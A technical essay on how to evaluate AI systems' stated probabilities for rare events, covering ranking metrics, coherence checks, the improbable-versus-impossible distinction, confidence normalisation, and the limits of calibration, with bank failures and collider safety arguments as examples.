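The AUC is the share of pairs of one event and one non-event that a system ranks correctly. Ten failures among 10,000 banks make 99,900 such pairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 shaky banks and 9,000 sound ones, a system that states the true probabilities (0.91% and 0.01%) has an AUC of about 0.905, but its Brier score is only slightly better than that of a system that gives every bank the same probability.

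The AUC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so dividing them all by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. A shaky bank's stated chance of failing would then drop from 1 in 110 to 1 in 110,000, which would be a disastrous error.

Estimating the AUC precisely also requires many events. When non-events vastly outnumber events, the AUC is essentially the average, across events, of the share of non-events ranked below each one. With ten events, an AUC of 0.90 and forecasts that take many different values, a common approximation puts the standard error at about 0.065. The 95% interval then runs from 0.77 to slightly above 1, the maximum possible AUC, so the approximation is crude. It takes about 107 events to reduce the standard error to 0.02.

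Adding non-events barely makes the AUC more precise. With 1,000 instead of 9,990, the standard error is still about 0.065. An evaluator testing a system on past years can therefore keep every failed bank and a random tenth of the others with little loss of precision.

For confidence in answers, each pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one, and the ranking depends on when the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state one probability before reasoning about a question and another after answering it. Before reasoning, a model can estimate only how likely it is to solve the question, but afterwards it can also judge the answer it gave. If a model gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, only the later probability has much chance of separating the right attempts from the wrong ones.

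### When most alarms are false

Suppose a system raises an alarm for nine of the ten banks that fail and for 5% of the 9,990 that don't. Its AUC is 0.925, but about 500 of its alarms are false, so only 9 of 509, or 1.8%, are right.

An alarm that is right 1.8% of the time can still be useful, because it raises a bank's estimated chance of failing from 0.1% to 1.8%. That justifies an intervention that costs less than 1.8% of the damage it would prevent. But the system could wrongly flag only nine banks, fewer than one in a thousand, for half of its alarms to be right.

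*Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of events that the alarms catch. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more events but usually reduces precision. To summarise this trade-off in one number, an evaluator can go down the ranking from the top, note the precision at each event, and take the average:

Average precision = (1/E) Σ k / (rank of the kth event)

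Here E is the number of events. The table compares two rankings of 10,000 banks with ten failures.

| Ranks of the ten failed banks | AUC | Average precision | Failures in the top 100 | Failures in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 | 0.945 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 to 9, and 5,455 | 0.945 | 0.90 | 9 | 9 |

The two rankings have the same AUC, but a regulator who can inspect only 100 banks should much prefer the one with nine failures at the top. A regulator who can inspect 1,000 and must not miss any failure should prefer the other ranking.

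Average precision has its own problems with rare events. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, so results from sets with different base rates aren't comparable. The rank of a single event can also change the result a lot. If the bank at rank 100 in the table's first row moved to rank 1, average precision would rise from 0.01 to 0.109.

Dropping non-events does little harm to the AUC but greatly inflates precision. If the test includes only a tenth of the surviving banks, the alarm that was right 1.8% of the time appears to be right 15% of the time. The evaluator has to count each remaining non-event ten times to get the correct figure.

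### Ties

When a system's confidence is concentrated on a few values, many pairs are tied. Suppose a system assigns a 1% chance of failure to 100 banks and 0% to the other 9,900, and four of the ten banks that fail are among the 100. The AUC is 0.695, and much of that comes from tied pairs, each of which counts as half.

Average precision has no definite value here, because the system gave no order within either group. It can range from 0.01 to 0.44, depending on whether the software lists the failed banks last or first within their groups. It is safer to measure precision only at thresholds where the stated probability changes, which gives 0.017. An evaluator should also report the share of tied pairs, since an AUC of 0.7 may come from a system that ranks many pairs wrongly or from one that ties most pairs.

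Ties are common in practice. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, whether its own trivia answers were right, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. In 33% of pairs of questions, both had the same confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), a newer model in the same series, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote out its probabilities. Its 960 answers took only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were either 5% or 95%, so at least a quarter of all pairs were tied.

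### Orders that logic fixes

Probabilities are *coherent* if together they obey the rules of probability. The table lists five of these rules, each with a set of answers that breaks it.

| Claims | Constraint | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | They sum to 1 | The bank will fail, 0.001; it won't, 0.99 |
| A conjunction and its parts | The conjunction is no likelier than either part | The bank will fail, 0.001; its largest borrower will default and it will fail, 0.002 |
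| A narrower and a wider event | The narrower event is no likelier | Failure by 2027, 0.002; failure by 2030, 0.001 |
| Rival claims | They sum to at most 1 | Each of 200 banks will be the first to fail, 0.01 |
| A contradiction and a possible claim | The contradiction ranks lower | The bank will both fail and never fail, 0.002; it will fail, 0.001 |

The constraints on negations and rival claims involve sums, so checking them requires numerical confidences. The other constraints can be checked from a ranking alone. The negation rule also has a version for systems that only rank claims. If "bank A will fail" ranks above "bank B will fail", then "bank B won't fail" must rank above "bank A won't fail".

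Some ties are acceptable, since a conjunction is as likely as one of its parts when that part guarantees the other. But a tie between a possible claim and a contradiction is a failure, whether or not a contradiction should get a probability of exactly zero.

For rare outcomes, a violation that looks trivial can be serious. If a system states 0.001 for a bank's failure and 0.99 for its survival, the two probabilities add up to 0.991, only 0.009 short of 1, but that gap is nine times the stated chance of failure. The answer about survival implies a 1-in-100 chance of failure, while the direct answer was 1 in 1,000. At least one of the answers must be wrong, whether or not the bank fails.

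The system could also have scored better whether the bank failed or survived. Raising both numbers by 0.0045, to 0.0055 and 0.9945, lowers the sum of their Brier scores by 0.00004 in either case. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better Brier score in every possible outcome.

### Pricing inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures incoherence by the largest profit a trader could guarantee from it, whatever the outcome. The paper treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a market that pays according to the log score. A trader who moves a price from p₀ to p₁ gains log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't.

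Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The trader moves the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which sum to 1, and gains about 0.01 either way. In general, if the forecaster states x for a claim and y for its negation:

Guaranteed profit = −2 log(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y))

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. They chose this pass mark to match the example of 0.5 and 0.6. It is reasonable for ordinary questions, but much too lenient for rare outcomes:

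| Stated for the claim | Stated for its negation | Chance of the claim implied by the negation | Ratio between the two answers' odds | Guaranteed profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.010 | Fail |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0047 | Pass |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | Pass |

The pair always passes when both answers imply that the claim has less than about a 1-in-100 chance. A given gap produces a larger profit near 0 and 1 than in the middle of the scale, but the increase is too small for the test to catch a tenfold or thousandfold disagreement about a small probability.

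A better measure for rare outcomes is the ratio of the odds implied by the two answers, which should be 1. Li, He and Li report the logarithm of this ratio alongside the plain gap. But before calculating it, they raise every probability below 0.01 to 0.01. That would turn the incoherent pair 0.001 and 0.99 into 0.01 and 0.99, which is coherent. An evaluator who uses this measure on rare outcomes needs a far lower floor.

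### Does consistency track accuracy?

These checks need no outcomes, so they would be very valuable if consistent forecasters were also accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether they are by running ten kinds of check on forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used one set of 242 questions from forecasting sites and another of 1,000 from news articles. The questions had already resolved, so they could also calculate each forecaster's Brier score.

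The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average guaranteed profit, or violation, and its Brier score. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Bounds on a conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
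| A narrower and a wider event | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Bounds on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check correlated most strongly with Brier score, while the negation check's correlation was positive on one set and negative on the other. Some of the correlation arises because better models generally do better across tasks. A forecaster's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score, not far below those for the combined checks. All these correlations are uncertain because there were so few forecasters, and none concerns rare events.

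Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the prices that the trader would set. The new forecasts broke the targeted rules less often, but their Brier scores and results on other checks did not reliably improve. Optimising for a single rule can reward very uninformative answers, since a forecaster that always states 50% passes the negation check perfectly.

Consistency may be more useful when researchers impose it on a model's internal numbers. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted coherent probabilities from models' embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to represent text. It suggests that models may lose information when they express probabilities in words. Models that were already more coherent yielded better estimates.

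When a question won't resolve for years, consistency is one of the few things an evaluator can measure now. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

### How coherent recent models are

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgments systematically broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed more than half of Paleka and colleagues' negation checks.

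*Beyond Calibration* provides newer evidence from 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label X, the researchers asked models whether the text's label was X and whether it was not X. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its probabilities, the sum of each pair differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. In 47 of the 480 pairs, it gave both the statement and its negation a probability above 50%.

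They also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Its average gap was smaller, at 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. The gap fell to 0.018 in pairs where Jev gave the label a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. That would be a good result for most purposes, but 0.018 is 18 times a probability of 1 in 1,000. Jev also gives only two decimal places, so it can't return a probability of 1 in 1,000.

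Some of this incoherence may come from how the probabilities are obtained rather than from the model's judgment. When the researchers read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from its next word instead of asking for a number, the average gap rose to 0.293, and most errors went the other way, with too little probability for both statements. Jev's answers changed by an average of 0.060 when the question replaced "not X" with the equivalent "either Y or Z", but by only 0.012 when the identical question was repeated. Coherence tests should therefore include paraphrases, to separate logical errors from sensitivity to wording.

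### A test from the likely to the contradictory

The same pair-counting method can test whether a system separates the improbable from the impossible. The evaluator writes sets of four claims, one at each level, with wording as similar as possible. For example, "The winner of the next Olympic men's 100-metre final will finish in..." could have these endings:

| Level | Ending |
|---|---|
| Likely | under 11 seconds but not under 9 seconds |
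| Improbable | under 9.5 seconds but not under 9 seconds |
| Physically impossible | under 0.0000002 seconds but not under 0.0000001 seconds |
| Self-contradictory | under 9 seconds but not under 11 seconds |

The physically impossible time would require running faster than light. The contradiction uses the same words as the likely claim but swaps the two numbers, so a system that responds only to vocabulary would rate the two claims alike.

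The system should rate each claim in a separate conversation, using a format such as "1 in n" that allows very small probabilities. Each set of four claims contains six pairs, and in each pair the less extreme claim should get the higher probability. The score is the share of correctly ordered pairs, with ties counting half, as in the AUC.

| Stated probabilities, from likely to contradictory | Correct | Tied | Inverted | Score |
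|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 1%, 0.0001%, 0% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95%, 1%, 0%, 0% | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 95%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 95%, 1%, 0%, 2% | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |

Evaluators should report ties and inversions separately. A tie may only mean that the system had no smaller number to give, which a finer answer format might fix. An inversion that persists when the question is repeated and paraphrased is a real error. Pairs within a set share most of their wording, so evaluators should compute any margin of error by resampling whole sets.

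*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) provides 70 ready-made sets. One begins "chilling a drink using" and ends with "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). The inconceivable items are category mistakes rather than contradictions, so a test of logic would need another ending, such as "a method that never cools it".

Their results from people are useful for comparison. When 50 people rated the likelihood of the events on an unmarked slider, coded from 0 to 100, the averages for the four levels were 92.2, 45.6, 5.0 and 4.2. The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable. But when 149 other people sorted the events into categories, they put 83% of the inconceivable items and 63% of the impossible ones where the researchers expected. People can apparently tell impossible events from inconceivable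 ones even when they rate them as equally unlikely. An AI system that gives both the same probability may also be able to tell them apart, so it makes sense to ask for the category as well as the probability.

People also disagreed about the boundary between improbable and impossible, and labelled 12% of the impossible items improbable. Some of this disagreement is justified. For example, a gas refrigerator does chill drinks using a flame. An evaluator should choose physical impossibilities that engineering can't get around, and have people check the items before using them.

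### Related words can mislead a model

Matched wording matters because language models can respond to associations between words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models, which predict text but have no training as assistants, on pairs of matched sentences. There were 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. A model was right about a pair if it gave the sentence about a possible event a higher probability than the sentence about an impossible one.

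The models did well when the possible event was typical. The hardest comparison was between an unusual but possible event described with an unrelated word, such as a car getting a parking ticket from an explorer, and an impossible event described with a related word, such as the car getting the ticket from a brake. Every model tested on that comparison performed at or below chance.

Larger models did no better. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout their training. Accuracy generally improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this comparison. The study covered only one kind of impossibility, in which an inanimate object does something only a living being can do. Word frequency also affected the results, but relatedness still had an effect after the researchers controlled for frequency.

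The study measured sentence probabilities, not stated confidence. A sentence's probability is the chance that a model would produce those words, which depends on their topic, style and frequency as well as on whether the event could happen. A model might assign the brake sentence the higher probability and still answer, if asked, that a brake can't issue a parking ticket.

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models contain more of this information than their sentence probabilities reveal. They recorded models' activations on matched sentences from *Shades of Zero* and averaged the differences between two versions, such as improbable and impossible. They used the resulting direction in the activations to classify new sentences. In models with 2 billion to 13 billion parameters, this method classified sentences at least as well as sentence probabilities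 did and sometimes far better, including on sentences designed to mislead through related words.

*Shades of Zero* and Lepori and colleagues also traced how a model learns these distinctions during training. In both, the model learned to separate the improbable from the impossible later than the impossible from the inconceivable. The distinction that matters most for rare outcomes therefore seems to be one of the hardest to learn.

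There seems to be no published test in which current models state probabilities for claims like these. *Beyond Calibration* comes closest, because it checks stated probabilities against logic, but its labels were all ordinary possibilities. A modern assistant may well get the parking ticket example right. It is still unknown whether it would also give a 1-in-a-million event a higher probability than an impossible one when the vocabulary is misleading.

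### Having a model rate the rival claims

A model that gives a high probability to its own answer may give equally high probabilities to incompatible answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of an actor about whom a model has little information. The model might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that merely including a claim in the question makes an uncertain model more likely to accept it.

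Their method, *distractor-normalized coherence* (DINCO), uses this inconsistency to correct the model's confidence. The model produces an answer and several rival answers, then rates each in a separate conversation. The method divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

Normalised confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence in the answer and its rivals)

In the example, 60% becomes 0.6/1.2, or 50%. A small separate model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat one another or don't really contradict the answer. The separate conversations are essential because a model given all the rivals together can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up to 100%.

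Finally, DINCO averages the normalised confidence with the share of repeated answers that agree with the main one. The table compares this average with agreement among ten repeated answers and with the model's original confidence, taken from the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if its answer was right. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are sets of factual questions.

| Model and questions | ECE, original | ECE, DINCO | AUC, original | AUC, repeated answers | AUC, DINCO |
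|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

DINCO greatly improved calibration, and it also improved ranking. It divides probabilities by a different total for each question, which moves doubtful answers down the ranking. Dividing every probability by the same number would leave the AUC unchanged. DINCO also nearly eliminated ties. For Qwen3-8B, the share of pairs with different confidence rose from 67% to 99.8%.

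The method did less well when the researchers used only a model's written text, as is usual with stated confidence. GPT-4.1's AUC was then 0.605 and Gemini's 0.697, both lower than the AUCs from counting how often repeated answers agreed. The method was still better calibrated than counting agreement.

Normalisation could be very helpful for rare outcomes when the list of rivals is complete. Suppose a system assigns each of 10,000 banks a 1% probability of being the first of them to fail this year. These probabilities sum to 100, and dividing by that total reduces each one to 1 in 10,000. But few questions come with such a list, and if the model omits some plausible rivals, the normalised probability will be too high. The formula also never raises a probability, so it can't correct one that is too low.

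The averaging step is unsuitable for tiny probabilities because one matching answer among five adds 0.1 to the final result, which would obscure a normalised probability of 0.001. An evaluator of rare outcomes should use the normalised confidence alone.

### Training a model on pairs

Developers can also use rankings as training data. It's often easy to say which of two claims is likelier, even if nobody knows the probability of either. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained language models to estimate the probability of a claim in a given context, partly from such comparisons. If claim 1 should be likelier than claim 2, and the model gives them probabilities q₁ and q₂, the penalty is:

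Ranking loss = max(0, δ − (q₁ − q₂))

The penalty disappears once q₁ exceeds q₂ by the margin δ. The researchers added this penalty to the ordinary training on numerical estimates from people and from other language models.

Adding the comparisons raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 75.5% to 95.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage. Some of the training comparisons came from HellaSwag. On COPA, a test of cause and effect that supplied none of them, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 89.3%. Agreement with numerical estimates improved on some question sets, stayed the same on another and fell slightly on others.

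This loss would work poorly for rare outcomes because its margin is a difference between probabilities. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the two claims have true probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The loss penalizes even a model that gives these exact probabilities, because they differ by only about 0.001. The model can avoid the penalty only by raising its probability for the likelier claim to at least 5%. The obvious remedy is to put the margin on the logarithm of the odds, so that the loss requires one claim to have, say, twice the odds of the other.

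### Coherent, correctly ordered and still wrong

A failed coherence check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a pass is only weak evidence that the answers are right. A system that mistakes every sound bank for a shaky one, and vice versa, can still obey all the rules of probability. Its probabilities for failure and survival sum to 1, it never rates failure by 2027 as more likely than failure by 2030, and it ranks contradictions at the bottom. On the 10,000 banks, its AUC would be about 0.095, far worse than chance. An evaluator could detect the error only by checking which banks actually failed or by using independent knowledge of the banks.

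Ranking claims in the correct order doesn't determine how probable each one is. One system might give a bank a 0.1% chance of failing by 2027, 0.2% by 2028 and 0.3% by 2029, while another gives 10%, 20% and 30%. Both sets of probabilities are coherent and rank the claims in the same order, but the second system's are 100 times higher.

Adding runs of coin tosses to the list, as in the comparisons described earlier, lets us compare the ranked outcomes with known probabilities, but it doesn't make the ranking accurate. If a system ranks a bank's failure as less likely than nine heads in a row but more likely than ten, the ranking implies a chance between 1 in 1,024 and 1 in 512. The bank's actual chance of failing could still be 1 in 50.

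## What a numerical score cannot show about a rare outcome

One AI system may put a bank's chance of failing at 1 in a million and another at 1 in a billion. An evaluator could test both for decades without learning which estimate is closer to the true probability, partly because there are too few events. Some of the difficulty would remain no matter how many forecasts resolved.

### One in a million or one in a billion

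The 3/n rule implies that ruling out a probability of 1 in a million takes about 3 million independent questions without an event, which is more than anyone can collect. If all 72,136 of Prophet Arena's questions had been about independent 1-in-a-million events, there would still be a 93% chance that none happened. For 1-in-a-billion events, that chance would be 99.99%, so seeing no events would favour the smaller probability by a factor of only 1.07.

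Calibration is even harder to judge for events that can happen only once. The statistician Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) defines calibration over a "conceptually infinite" sequence of forecasts, grouped by stated probability. A single event has no such sequence, and either result is possible under any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

A small probability can also be justified by calculation rather than by counting outcomes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) note in *Probing the Improbable* that running a lottery requires getting probabilities below 1 in a million right. A lottery operator calculates the odds from the number of possible draws, and only has to check that each ball is equally likely to come up. Similarly, about 10,000 tosses will usually show a coin's chance of heads to within about 1%. If the tosses are independent, a 1% error for one toss grows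 to about 22% for twenty heads in a row, which is still small enough for a good estimate of a one-in-a-million event.

Banks have no mechanism as simple as a lottery's, so people usually look at similar events instead. This requires choosing a *reference class*, the group of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the probability. The figures below are invented and concern a small rural bank that has lent heavily to a single industry.

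| Reference class | Years of bank records | Failures | Yearly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 200,000 | 400 | 0.2% | 0.18% to 0.22% |
| Small rural banks | 20,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.02% to 0.09% |
| Small rural banks with heavy lending to one industry | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| This bank | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |

The bank belongs to all four classes, and the rates for the second and third differ by a factor of 20. Narrower classes resemble the bank more closely but contain fewer cases, and no calculation determines how narrow the class should be. The intervals don't help with this choice, because each one covers only the chance variation within its own class.

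An evaluator can at least test a *rule* for choosing classes. If forecasts based on the third kind of class get better log scores over thousands of past banks than forecasts based on the second, that is a good reason to use the third kind for the next bank. The test doesn't help with an event that has no close precedents, such as the first failure of a new kind of institution.

Even then, people may have to use some number to make a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the public assessment of AI risk, compares their problem with that of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, also without large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that risk managers often have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments, so AI differs from the shuttle only in degree. That is a fair defence of using such probabilities,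 but it doesn't give an evaluator anything to score them against.

Ord and his co-authors suggest a partial check. If the theory behind an estimate also predicts smaller, more common disasters, it can be tested against how often those happen. For example, a model that gives a 1-in-a-billion chance that every bank in a country will fail should also predict how often two or three fail together. If it gets these common cases wrong, there is little reason to trust its estimate for the rare one. Even if it gets them right, extrapolating to the worst case has the difficulties described in the section on extreme sizes.

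### When the reasoning behind the number may be wrong

Suppose an AI system offers an argument that some catastrophe has a 1-in-a-billion chance of happening. The argument may contain a mistake, and it can't fully account for that possibility itself, since this would take a further argument that could also be mistaken. The figure of 1 in a billion is therefore the probability of the catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

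P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if it is, that possibility adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 to the probability of catastrophe. The case where the argument is right adds only about 0.000000001. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original figure and comes almost entirely from the chance that the argument is wrong.

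| Chance the argument is wrong | Chance of the event if it is | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

The second row is Ord and colleagues' example. The original figure holds only in the last row, where the argument is about as reliable as the most reliable things people do.

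Outcomes are unlikely to reveal the problem. If 10,000 independent questions each concern an event with a true probability of 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the events will occur.

Ord and colleagues use published error rates to estimate how often arguments are wrong. One study of biomedical papers found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The true rate of flaws is probably higher, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, where people have strong reasons to be careful, about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong.

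They also divide an argument into its background theory, the model it applies to the case, and the calculations. If mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Models can fail even in serious work by excellent physicists. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. The chance of error also grows with the number of steps in an argument. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one.

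Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in that analysis after the collider had run for five years. The analysis treated the survival of the Earth and stars despite natural collisions as evidence of safety, but no one would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected bound was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so correcting the flaw left the conclusion reassuring.

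For this reason, the chance of the event if the argument is wrong matters just as much as the other term. Ord and colleagues consider it the hardest to estimate. A sensible starting point is the probability one would give without the argument, which for a bank is the rate in a suitable reference class. With the 0.2% rate for all banks and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, the total is about 1 in 500,000. This will be too low if the conditions that make the argument fail also make the event more likely, as when a financial crisis both invalidates a risk model and causes banks to fail.

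An evaluator could measure part of an AI system's error rate directly by giving it thousands of problems with small reference probabilities and counting the answers that are wrong by more than a factor of ten. This would test the system's calculations and perhaps its simpler models, but not whether it can recognise that its background theory is wrong, so the result is best read as a lower bound on the chance of a flaw.

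Uncertainty about an argument could lower an estimate of 30% as easily as raise it, but it tends to raise an estimate of 1 in a billion because almost any alternative is higher. The second term never disappears, but independent arguments can shrink it, so a safety argument can still be good enough. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would be harmless: they should evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge if they don't, and the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that still exist. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three reasons failed.

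It is unclear how far this lowers the probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the estimate has a far greater chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues calculated that limiting the LHC's expected deaths to 1,000 would require a risk below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought that such a low figure needed its own supporting argument. The LHC's safe operation since then can't settle the matter, because it would be expected whether the risk was 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

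Their method also applies to their own paper, as they acknowledge. In their example, even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and one should take the figure of 1 in a billion at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

### Should anything get a probability of zero?

If an argument shows that an event is impossible, the first term of the formula is zero but the second usually isn't. *Cromwell's rule* gives a related reason to avoid extreme probabilities. It reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

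The case for the rule comes from how evidence changes probabilities:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose a system gives a claim odds of 1 to a billion, then receives evidence that is a trillion times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour. If the system had started with odds of zero, the same multiplication would have left them at zero.

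In *Infinite Certainty*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the argument to mathematics. He reads 99.99% confidence as a claim that one could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and make about one mistake. At 99.9999%, the claim covers a million statements, which would take about a year to say at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. He doubts that he could manage even 99.99% for statements like "53 is a prime number". He concludes that nobody is entitled to 100% confidence, even in "2 + 2 = 4", because a person's knowledge of it is fallible even if it is true without exception.

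The argument's weak point is the phrase "equal confidence". Whether someone would make one error in 10,000 statements or none depends on which statements count as similar, which is the reference class problem again. The argument still works well against a system that often states 100% confidence, because an evaluator can collect those answers and count the errors.

Contradictions are a harder case for Yudkowsky. A commenter on his essay asks whether he would be less than certain of the law of non-contradiction, which says that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Probability theory depends on that law, and its axioms give "A and not A" a probability of exactly zero. A forecaster who knowingly gave it a higher probability would be incoherent, and a trader could make a guaranteed profit from that.

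But a reasoner can mistake a consistent sentence for a contradiction. "The bank failed and is still open" sounds contradictory but can be true if the government rescued the bank. Suppose a system misreads 1 in every 10,000 sentences that it takes for contradictions, and half of the misread sentences are true. A sentence that it takes for a contradiction then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being true. This doesn't conflict with the axioms, which require a probability of zero only for actual contradictions.

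Evaluators can accept a probability of exactly zero for a contradiction written in plain logical symbols, and either zero or a very small number for one written in ordinary language. It would be useful to mix in sentences that only look contradictory. If a system gives zero to 2,000 sentences and four of them are true, then about 1 in 500 of the sentences it gives zero are true. The log score would be infinite, which would not show that rate.

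### Calibration without knowledge

Good calibration is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears. A system can be calibrated by giving every bank the same base rate, which requires only that the rate be accurate. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even the base rate.

Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent, called Nature, that can choose the outcomes to make the forecaster look as bad as possible. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule and Nature can predict the forecasts, it can make the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) traces this kind of result to Oakes, who argued that no fixed forecasting algorithm can be calibrated on every sequence.

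A forecaster who chooses partly at random can win. Nature may know the odds of each forecast but must settle the outcome without knowing which one the forecaster draws. One simple procedure works like this:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and keep a record of how often the event happened after each.
2. If some forecast has matched its record exactly, use it. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Such a pair must exist, because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low.
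3. Choose one of the pair at random, with odds that depend on the sizes of their past errors.

A forecaster can choose at random between two neighboring forecasts on a scale, and the outcome then changes only the chosen forecast's record. If the event happens, the record gets worse for the lower forecast and better for the higher one. If it doesn't happen, the record gets better for the lower forecast and worse for the higher one. With the right odds of choosing each, these effects nearly cancel on average, so the total error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. The forecaster ends up calibrated, to within the spacing of the scale, without knowing anything about the events.

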